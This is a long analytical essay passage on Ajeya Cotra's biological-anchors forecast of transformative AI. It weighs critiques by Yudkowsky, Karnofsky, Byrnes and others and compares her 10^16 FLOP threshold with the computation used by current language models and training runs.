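These figures are for the algorithms of 2020. To get a date, Cotra also had to predict how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computation would get cheaper and how much developers would spend. These predictions were the least accurate part of her forecast. Using later data from Epoch AI, the retrospective finds that better algorithms tripled the value of each FLOP every year, while she had expected a gain of about 30%. When growth in hardware and spending is included, effective training computation grew by a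 factor of about 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

Faster growth also makes the date depend less on the brain estimate. With α at 0.8, a tenfold error in F changes the estimated training computation 63-fold. Developers would make up that difference in a little over three years at the growth rate Cotra expected, and in less than two at the rate Epoch AI measured.

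## Whether machines built differently need a similar amount

Cotra's training estimates and Moravec's hardware forecasts both depend on the assumption that the amount of computation a brain uses is a useful guide to how much a machine needs. Yudkowsky (2021) rejects that assumption in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue in which he argues with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He accepts that brains prove human-level AI is possible, but thinks brains and machines use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs.

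### The comparison with 20 watts

Yudkowsky's main argument is an analogy with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will also need about 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. Neurons use energy to pump ions and chips use it to switch transistors, so the brain's power use is a poor guide to a machine's. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of computation, and that people find the comparison more convincing there only because they know less about how brains and future machines use computation.

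A weakness of Yudkowsky's analogy is that the energy a task takes depends heavily on the hardware, whereas the number of operations depends on the task and the method. Any machine that finds an object in a picture has to do some arithmetic on most parts of the picture. AI systems have also improved as developers gave them more computation, while drawing more power helps a program only if it allows more computation. The analogy shows that a forecaster needs an argument for expecting similar amounts of computation, but it doesn't show that the amounts will differ.

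He also argues that the amount of computation people need depends on what they know. Researchers who understood intelligence well could build a mind with little computation, while those who understood nothing about it might have to rerun evolution. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, and human-level AI arrives when the rising supply of computing power meets it. Nobody knows how to graph the requirement, although forecasters can graph the supply.

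Chess provides some evidence that the computation a task needs depends on the program. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, a modern program could have won the 1995 computer world championship with about a fiftieth of the computation used by the winner, Fritz. No practical amount of extra computation would make Fritz play as well as the best programs of 2015. At the 1995 level of play, though, better hardware mattered even more than better software, cutting the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. In another comment, Carl Shulman argues that forecasters should pay most attention to computation, because it has grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. That is a good reason to track the available computation, but it doesn't show how much transformative AI needs.

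### Moravec's forecast

Yudkowsky's main historical example is Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. In the dialogue, Moravec uses the retina to estimate that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He expects supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and concludes that human-level AI will arrive around then. He adds that even an error of a factor of 1,000 would move the date by only ten years.

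The imaginary Moravec defends the last step by saying that evolution has no foresight, so engineers with as much computation should soon be able to match its results. Yudkowsky replies that, if so, the supercomputers of 1988 should have come closer to matching a spider's agility and vision. This is a fair test because a spider's brain needs far less computation than a person's. Shor's comparison with bees suggests that machines caught up with insects on one visual task, but only about thirty years later.

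Several commenters object that Yudkowsky misreads Moravec's book. They quote a passage in which Moravec predicts that a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Paul Christiano reads Moravec as expecting AI to transform the world between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. If so, the forecast has not failed yet, and it is poor evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that estimates from biology never work. Yudkowsky's logical objection still applies, because the program need not arrive when the hardware does.

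### Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky explicitly rejects the figure of 10^16, even as the middle of a wide range. When the imaginary Open Philanthropy asks whether the calculation at least gives a rough upper limit, he answers that this assumes the method would work at all. He mostly expected that a network like GPT-3, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

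Yudkowsky also thinks Cotra's dates are too late, because people will find methods that need less computation. His imaginary opponents object that this is hard to reconcile with his first answer, since an estimate that is reliably too late is an upper limit on the date. Yudkowsky partly accepts this, but says he thinks Cotra's method reveals very little about dates and expects AI earlier for separate reasons.

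Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with much of the criticism. He doubts that developers will build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra's calculation describes. A new algorithm could bring it much sooner, and a shortage of suitable training data could delay it. He uses the calculation only to judge which dates would be surprising:

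- By 2060, on Cotra's projections, developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on very demanding tasks, and they would have had forty years to solve other problems. Karnofsky gives transformative AI a 50% chance by then.
- By 2100, they could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. He gives it a chance of about two in three.
- By 2036, he thinks the chance is at least 10% but no more than 50%.

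These are close to Cotra's own probabilities. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the dispute, gives those as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky's argument about energy counts against using 10^16 as the most likely requirement for the first transformative system. Karnofsky's reply instead depends on brute-force training being likely to work if developers have enough computation and decades to improve it. Yudkowsky's prediction about GPT-3 is therefore the more relevant objection to Karnofsky, but it has held up poorly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with having been right that larger models would keep improving, and finds that most of those who challenged her assumptions were wrong. Developers have changed their training methods as well as the size of their models, so this isn't a clean test of Yudkowsky's prediction. The retrospective also considers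 Cotra's date in the 2050s no longer plausible, as Yudkowsky expected.

An upper limit on the computation needed can't rule out transformative AI at an early date, because a method that needs less computation may exist. Karnofsky therefore needs other reasons for putting the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at no more than 50%. He argues that training on long tasks might cost too much by then and that fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right data. He also sees no particular reason to expect a completely different method so soon.

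### Machines that need less

Yudkowsky is confident that a human-level mind could run on less computation than the brain usefully performs. One of his reasons is that neurons are slow. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so recognising something at a glance takes no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by using many neurons at once, whereas a chip can do a billion steps one after another.

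Finding a word in an alphabetical list of a million shows why this can matter. A machine with time for 20 steps in sequence can check the middle word, discard the half that can't contain the target, and repeat until one word remains. A slower machine with time for only one step has to compare the target with all million words at once. That takes 50,000 times as many comparisons, because the machine can't use the result of one to choose the next.

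Yudkowsky adds that neurons are noisy, so exact arithmetic takes more synapses than transistors, and that evolution has had little time to refine general intelligence. He also says the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy physics allows for its computation. This last point is weaker, because the brain could waste energy on each operation without using more operations than it needs.

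Yudkowsky doesn't calculate how much less computation would be enough. He has suggested that people might eventually run human-level AI on a home computer from 1995, and that a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, a 1982 chip. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes reports a good objection to the claim about the 286. Processing video in real time takes at least a few operations for every point in every frame, which is more than the chip can do. Byrnes also doubts that its maximum of 16 megabytes of memory could hold enough knowledge. The claim about the 1995 computer is harder to refute, but Yudkowsky thought it might take a hundred or a thousand years to get close to that, so it has little bearing on the first systems.

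Byrnes bases his own low figure on 10^14 synapses instead of Carlsmith's upper value of 10^15, which he thinks comes partly from treating all neurons as if they had as many connections as the large cells of the cortex. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second and one FLOP per spike, the brain needs 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He then guesses, without offering a justification, that a program could cut this by another factor of 100 or so, to 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, by using the brain's learning methods directly instead of simulating neurons. This is why he calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit.

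One of his examples shows how much extra computing power it can take to reproduce unnecessary detail. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that imitated it perfectly had trouble keeping up on a 3-gigahertz computer, but programs that imitated it well enough to play the games ran on 25-megahertz machines, which are about 120 times slower.

Byrnes thinks there is a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090, a graphics processor capable of 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He was far more optimistic than the forecasters on Metaculus, whose median at the time was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for human-level AI. But his estimate is for three years after people widely know how to build such a system, while Cotra's is for a model that developers could train with the methods of 2020, so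 both could be right. Byrnes's main worry about his estimate is that researchers will miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with more computation, which Cotra's margin roughly allows for.

He also quotes Christiano's 2018 remark that beating people at chess takes a far smaller brain than an insect's. Byrnes estimates that a program that can do this needs fewer than 50 million parameters, while a bee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind no larger than a crow's could outdo people at science if designed for that purpose. Chess shows that a task people find very hard may need little computation, but not that science is such a task.

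### Machines that need more

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reach a far higher figure. They accept that AI may differ from a brain as much as an aeroplane differs from a bird, but consider the brain the best starting point available. They multiply their estimated probabilities for ten events that would all have to happen for AI to do nearly all valuable work at the cost of human labour by 2043, and get 0.4%. They give the lowest probability, 16%, to the cost of running an AI equivalent to one person falling below $25 an hour.

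They estimate the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They start from 10^15 to 10^16 and multiply by about 1,000, because real neurons are more complicated than the units in artificial networks. They then multiply by 100, because a neuron is always computing whether to fire, even when it stays silent. They give an 80% chance that a machine will need an amount within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. Cotra's 10^16 is at the bottom of that range.

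They misstate Carlsmith's results. They summarise his range as 10^15 to 10^21, but his range from counting synapses, firing and learning is 10^13 to 10^17. His central estimate is 10^15, and he gives less than a 10% chance that 10^21 is too low. Their summary makes 10^20 to 10^21 look like the high end of a normal range, but Carlsmith considers such figures unlikely. They also say that he counts only spikes, although he includes a separate estimate for the computation that determines when a neuron fires.

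The factor of 1,000 relies on the large network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a computer simulation of one neuron, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe it as predicting laboratory recordings. Their two factors together bring their estimate close to the 2 × 10^21 that Carlsmith calculated for replacing every neuron with such a network. The smaller neuron model published in 2023 suggests about 10^18 instead.

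Their cost estimate assumes that an H100 processor does 10^15 useful FLOP/s for $2.50 an hour. The same price gives very different costs for the other estimates:

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10^14 | $0.25 |
| Carlsmith, central figure for the brain | 10^15 | $2.50 |
| Cotra, central figure for a machine | 10^16 | $25 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10^17 | $750 |
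| Smaller neuron model of 2023 | 10^18 | $2,500 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, brain | 10^20 to 10^21 | $250,000 to $2.5 million |

At Cotra's figure, computation already cost about $25 an hour in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect hardware to become 10 to 100 times cheaper per FLOP over fifteen years, so a system that needs 10^18 FLOP/s would then cost between $25 and $250 an hour. Their pessimism about cost therefore depends mainly on their estimate for the brain. They would still be pessimistic about 2043 if they raised the 16% to 100%, since their total would rise to only 2.5%. This is partly because they also doubt that AI will learn jobs faster than people do, and they see a 30% chance that a war will derail progress.

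### Memory and bandwidth

All these costs assume that the processor can run at full speed. Carlsmith's estimate likewise assumes ample memory and bandwidth. Most computers store data separately from the circuits that do the arithmetic and must move it between them, whereas a synapse both stores a weight and applies it. Byrnes quotes the AI writer Jacob Cannell, who points out that graphics processors of about 2022 could perform up to 10^15 simple operations per second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second from memory. Such a processor has to use each byte in about 1,000 operations to run at full speed.

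This could matter a great deal for a model that copies the brain's synapses. Suppose the program stores each synaptic weight in one byte and reads it whenever a spike arrives:

- Arithmetic: 10^13 to 10^14 additions per second, which takes about one RTX 4090 at most.
- Data movement: 10^13 to 10^14 bytes per second, which takes 10 to 100 of them, since each moves 10^12.
- Storage: 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes, which is thousands of times more than such a card holds.

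The fewer FLOP a spike requires, the more likely bandwidth rather than arithmetic is the limit. At 100 FLOP per spike, arithmetic and data movement would require about the same number of processors.

Byrnes tries to avoid this problem by arguing that a brain stores far fewer bits than it has synapses. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex holds roughly the knowledge stored in a large language model, which he thinks would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold 10^11 bits, or about 10 gigabytes, and an RTX 4090 could read all of it 100 times a second.

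In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. He also acknowledged that a system may need much more memory to learn something than to store what it has learned. The new limit is well above the 16 gigabytes he had assumed for the computer's memory, but he kept his headline probabilities.

Cannell objected that a compressed memory would take more computation to use, and he expects training to need about 1,000 processors because of memory. Byrnes answers by comparing GPT-3 with part of the cortex. GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process an input and learn from it. If the cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP in the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take. GPT-3 is more compact, yet it uses a tenth of the computation. The comparison holds only if one pass through GPT-3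 is comparable to a human thought, and Byrnes calls the analogy vague.

Bandwidth is less of a problem in training, because developers can process many examples together and use each weight many times after fetching it once. Running many copies of a model together helps in the same way. The limit is most serious when running a single copy at human speed, as in Byrnes's claim about a gaming computer.

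### A ceiling or a central guess

A forecaster who uses the brain as a ceiling has to assume that engineers can copy its methods and that their computers will have enough memory. The ceiling should also come from the top of the range of brain estimates. Carlsmith gives a 55% chance that a model with every neuron and synapse would need more than 10^15 FLOP/s, and a 25% chance that it would need more than 10^17. Spreading the probability between those figures evenly across the orders of magnitude gives about a 40% chance that it would need more than 10^16. The brain's tasks may take less computation than this model does, but 10^16 is still too low to be a safe ceiling. A cautious forecaster would use at least 10^17, or 10^21 to leave only about a 5% chance that the model needs more.

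Using 10^16 as a central guess requires a different assumption, that the computation developers waste and the computation they save will differ by only about a factor of ten. Nothing in biology guarantees this, as Yudkowsky argues. The best evidence comes from tasks that both machines and animals can do, and for narrow skills such as chess and classifying images it mostly favours the machine. Cotra had no similar comparison for the ability she considered most important, learning new skills quickly. Her figure is therefore a reasonable rough middle value for systems trained with methods like those of 2020, provided the forecaster also keeps her three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. For a system that works in some other way, forecasters have no particular reason to start from 10^16 instead of 10^14 or 10^18.

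## How the threshold compares with AI systems in use

When Cotra chose 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, no machine did enough human work to test the figure against. Language models now do a good deal of paid work, and we can measure their computation in her unit. Cotra notes that in a simple neural network, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition each time the network runs. A language model runs once per token, so it performs about 2 FLOP per token for each parameter it uses.

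Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a fraction of its parameters on any one token. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters in total, of which 52 billion are active at a time. At a human reading speed of roughly five tokens a second, that gives:

1. FLOP per token: 2 × 52 × 10^9 = about 1.04 × 10^11
2. FLOP per subjective second: 5 × 1.04 × 10^11 = about 5.2 × 10^11
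3. Distance from the threshold: 10^16 ÷ (5.2 × 10^11) = about 19,000

Mistral Large 4 therefore runs on 1/19,000 of Cotra's central figure, about 1/1,900 of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, and about 1/20 of the bottom of his range. The calculation leaves out the work of comparing each new token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The model accepts up to a million tokens, so the true figure could be considerably higher for a very long document.

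The companies with the strongest models mostly keep their parameter counts secret. A model with ten times as many active parameters as Mistral Large 4 would still use 1,900 times less computation than 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. Cotra thought it quite unlikely that a transformative model would run on only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, which is about what Mistral Large 4 uses.

The gap in stored parameters is much smaller. Cotra expected a transformative model to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, some 290 times as many as Mistral Large 4. She assumed that a model would perform about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, whereas Mistral Large 4 performs about 0.5, because it uses only a minority of its parameters for each token.

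Commercial pressure has also kept models small. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, developers before 2023 chose the model size that reached a given capability with the least training computation, so models grew with their budgets. After GPT-4's release, demand overwhelmed providers, and models that were cheap to run became more valuable. Today's model sizes therefore partly reflect the cost of serving customers, and developers could probably train larger models.

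### Hidden reasoning and teams of agents

A model can also use more computation by producing more tokens. Since about 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, often in text the user never sees. Suppose a person needs one minute to answer a question, and a model the size of Mistral Large 4 writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning first. It performs about 10^15 FLOP. By Cotra's definition it has spent 2,000 subjective seconds on the question, and its computation per subjective second hasn't changed. But if we divide the total by the 60 seconds the person took, the result is more than thirty times higher:

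| How the model works | Tokens per second of human work | FLOP per second of human work | Times below 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads or writes at human speed | 5 | 5 × 10^11 | 19,000 |
| Writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning on a one-minute question | 170 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 580 |
| 100 copies do the same, and a program picks the best answer | 17,000 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 6 |

Both ways of counting are useful. Carlsmith's tasks come with deadlines, such as a week to review a paper, so a comparison with the brain should count everything the machine computes in the time a person would take. Cotra's definition is the right one for estimating training computation, which depends on the computation in each pass through the network. The two counts are the same for a model that uses about one pass per word, but they differ when the model does hidden reasoning. People also think without reading or writing anything,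 and no one knows how many tokens correspond to a second of silent thought.

The computation that parallel agents need for a job depends on whether they divide the work or repeat it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of counting how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse. One person might need ten hours, but 300 people could split up the pages and finish in about a minute. If 300 copies of a model split up the book, they use more FLOP per second than one copy would, but about the same total FLOP. But if 100 copies all attempt the same problem and 99 of the answers are discarded, the job takes 100 times the computation.

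A user could already reach the threshold of 10^16 FLOP per second of human work by buying enough tokens. An eight-hour job would take about 2.8 billion tokens, which would cost about $5,800 at Mistral's price of $2.10 per million output tokens. A person paid $25 an hour would cost $200. The same $200 would buy enough tokens for about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second of human work, a thirtieth of the threshold.

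That limit matters in a dispute about whether extra reasoning has undermined Cotra's forecast. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that it has, because developers can now improve results by increasing the number of tokens as well as the size of the model. A commenter replies that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so outside some narrow fields it can add little compared with the many orders of magnitude in Cotra's estimates. At Mistral's prices, reasoning could increase several hundredfold before it costs more than a person, which is a large increase for a single task but small compared with the range of her training estimates.

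### Training runs so far

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. That is 500 times the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs by adulthood, and 1/20,000 of Cotra's estimate of 10^31 FLOP for a short-horizon model.

Cotra's estimates, however, are for the algorithms of 2020. If better algorithms tripled the value of each FLOP every year, as Epoch AI's data suggest, five years of progress multiplied it by 3^5, or 243. Training Grok 4 would then have taken about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with the methods of 2020:

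| Cotra's hypothesis | Median FLOP | Grok 4 as a share of it | The same, adjusted for algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, after her adjustments | 10^28 | 1/20 | 12 times |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 1/20,000 | 1/80 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 1/60,000,000 | 1/250,000 |

On the adjusted figures, developers have exceeded the lifetime hypothesis's median estimate of the computation needed without producing a transformative system. This is evidence against the hypothesis, though Cotra had given it only a 5% probability. If effective computation keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest training runs will reach the short-horizon median in about 2027 and the medium-horizon median in about 2030.

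The adjustment is rough because researchers measure progress in algorithms on abilities that models already have, and the same improvements may save less computation on abilities that no model has yet.

### What current systems can do

In July 2020, Cotra wrote that code-completion programs were already "a little bit useful" for routine programming. One of them ran on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. She guessed that short-horizon training could produce models able to automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable work, including customer service, scheduling and looking up citations.

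Software agents have gone well beyond that. METR, where Cotra now works, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a human expert would need. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. Cotra warns against taking the number literally, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and it had timed people on only five of them. The model solved 14 of the 19 at least once in six attempts and four of them every time. The best models now fail so few tasks that METR can hardly measure the differences between them.

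Agents do better still when the goal is precisely specified. They have written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that progress in 2026 will be a decent amount faster than in 2025, revising an earlier expectation that it would be a bit slower.

Models have also improved quickly at mathematics. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems, and later models have scored far higher. Such benchmarks need problems with checkable answers, which many jobs don't have.

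Software engineering is only part of AI research, and automating all of that research is closer to what Cotra means by transformative. In March 2026, Cotra thought AI systems still seemed worse than human researchers at research judgement and creativity. She thought full automation was much more likely within the next three to five years than in 2026.

According to *My picture of the present in AI*, code from AI systems tends to be sloppier and less reliable than code from human engineers, and often nobody fully understands it. These weaknesses do limited harm in AI research, where many experiments are small and self-contained.

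A commenter on Cotra's essay points out that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people still write them themselves every day. One explanation is that a time horizon measured on software tasks doesn't carry over to other work. Another is that succeeding half the time isn't good enough for most jobs, and that many tasks are hard to separate from the rest of a job.

### Why the forecast came out too late

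By 2026, many forecasters thought Cotra's original median, in the early 2050s, was much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander mainly blames her estimate of algorithmic progress, the part of the forecast on which she said she had spent the least time. She relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that a 2019 image classifier needed 44 times less training computation than AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network, to perform equally well. At that rate, the computation needed halves every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year.

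Cotra lowered this rate to about 30% because researchers had been competing directly on image classification and could not do so on a transformative system that did not exist. Epoch AI later put the figure at 200%, which would make even the unadjusted rate far too low. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and left little room for improvement, while developers of the most advanced models still had plenty.

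Cotra's projections imply that effective training computation would grow about 600-fold in five years, but at the rate Alexander reports, it grew about 140,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster improvement in algorithms accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference between the two annual rates, and faster growth in physical computation accounts for the rest.

Alexander takes his numbers from John Crox's 2025 report card on a 2023 model by Tom Davidson. The model extended Cotra's work to include AI speeding up AI research. Alexander says Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. But the new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also cut the training computation required from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a 5,000-fold reduction. He based the cut on his own estimate, which he admits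 is hard to support with data, that systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research.

So the calculation behind Alexander's diagnosis also changes the requirement. If a 5,000-fold reduction in training computation came entirely from using a smaller model, Cotra's training formula would imply about 110 times less run-time computation. That would lower her threshold from 10^16 to about 10^14.

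*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* blames the requirement. It compares Cotra's method to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.6, because some of the errors cancel. But if one guess has no connection to reality, the result is unreliable however good the others are. The essay argues that Cotra's requirement was such a guess, and notes that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised her model, replaced that part with his own estimates.

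This is a fair warning about the method, but a late forecast doesn't show which input was wrong. With Epoch AI's growth rates and Cotra's own medium-horizon requirement, the rough calculation above gives 2030, about the same date as Crox. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the narrower criticism that Cotra's forecast looked more certain than it was because she used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and for how fast computation would get cheaper. Her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

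Faster algorithms are also hard to separate from a lower requirement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training computation needed for a given capability, through either better algorithms or better data. Every such gain lowers the requirement for a system built today. If the computation needed fell by a factor of three every year from 2020 to 2026 and the whole saving came from smaller models, Cotra's threshold would have fallen about 40-fold, to 2.6 × 10^14 FLOP per subjective second. Mistral Large 4 would still be 500 times below it.

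### What Cotra changed

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI to about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives a lower bar for transformative AI as the most important reason. She had earlier pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of the work in machine learning would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon learn to automate the other sciences.

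This did affect the threshold. Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so she expected the necessary model to be "appreciably smaller". She did not replace 10^16 with a new figure, though, and her other changes concerned other inputs:

- **Horizon length.** A model that automates AI research might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, so she gave more weight to short horizons. She also added a hypothesis in which training takes about as much computation as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. The horizon is then about one subjective second instead of 32, which makes training about 32 times cheaper.
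- **Hardware.** She had assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and now thought the true figure was nearly ten times higher. In her training formula this saves about as much money as making the model 3.6 times smaller.
- **Feedback.** Profitable AI products would attract more money for research, and AI systems would do some of that research themselves. Her 2020 forecast had simply extended past trends.

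A commenter doubted the lower bar because many of the results that surprised forecasters came from fairly simple techniques and enormous amounts of computation. If computation limits AI research, automating the researchers may not speed it up very much.

Cotra also admitted that starting from the brain gave her little help in predicting what the next few models could do. She compared this to asking how well a mouse could program if people had bred mice for programming over thousands of years.

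Cotra's 2026 forecasts start from measured performance and don't depend on how much computation a brain uses. In January she expected the best models to reach a METR time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought more than 100 hours was likely. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated before the year ended, by which she meant that dismissing every human researcher and engineer would slow progress by only 25%.

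### Was the threshold too high?

Systems that run on a tiny fraction of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second can do software tasks that take an expert a day or more. Cotra's threshold may have been much too high. Or these systems may not be transformative yet, and the abilities they lack may require far larger models. Both explanations could be partly right if the requirement is above what today's models use but well below 10^16.

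A machine that already does a task as well as a person is a more direct existence proof for that task than the brain, because nobody has to convert neurons into FLOP. Suppose a model the size of Mistral Large 4 used ten million tokens to finish a programming job that takes a person eight hours. That would be about 3.6 × 10^13 FLOP per second of human work, so the job could not require more. Results like this can show that 10^16 FLOP per second is too high for programming or solving mathematical problems, but they put no upper limit on the computation needed for tasks that machines still fail at, such as choosing which research is worth doing.

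Cotra's test for full automation of AI research could help decide between the explanations. If a system passed it while using less than 10^14 FLOP per second of human work, 10^16 would be too high for the lower bar she adopted in 2022. Economic growth is a less reliable sign. Even if the software were already good enough, growth could stay slow because firms are slow to adopt AI or because much work is manual.

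Learning new skills as efficiently as a person, which she considered essential in 2020, would be a better test of her original threshold. Her 2022 update describes two results that would count as evidence. A model trained on many video games might learn to play an unfamiliar one decently in a few hours, or a model might do well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. If small models could do this, the case for needing a brain-sized one would be much weaker.

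Developers could also compare models of different sizes trained in the same way. If the remaining failures disappear when a model gets more tokens or better data, size isn't the obstacle. If they become less frequent only as the number of active parameters grows, the requirement may well be closer to Cotra's figure. Outsiders can't easily make this comparison for the strongest systems, because they would need to know how many active parameters each system has and how many tokens it used on each task.
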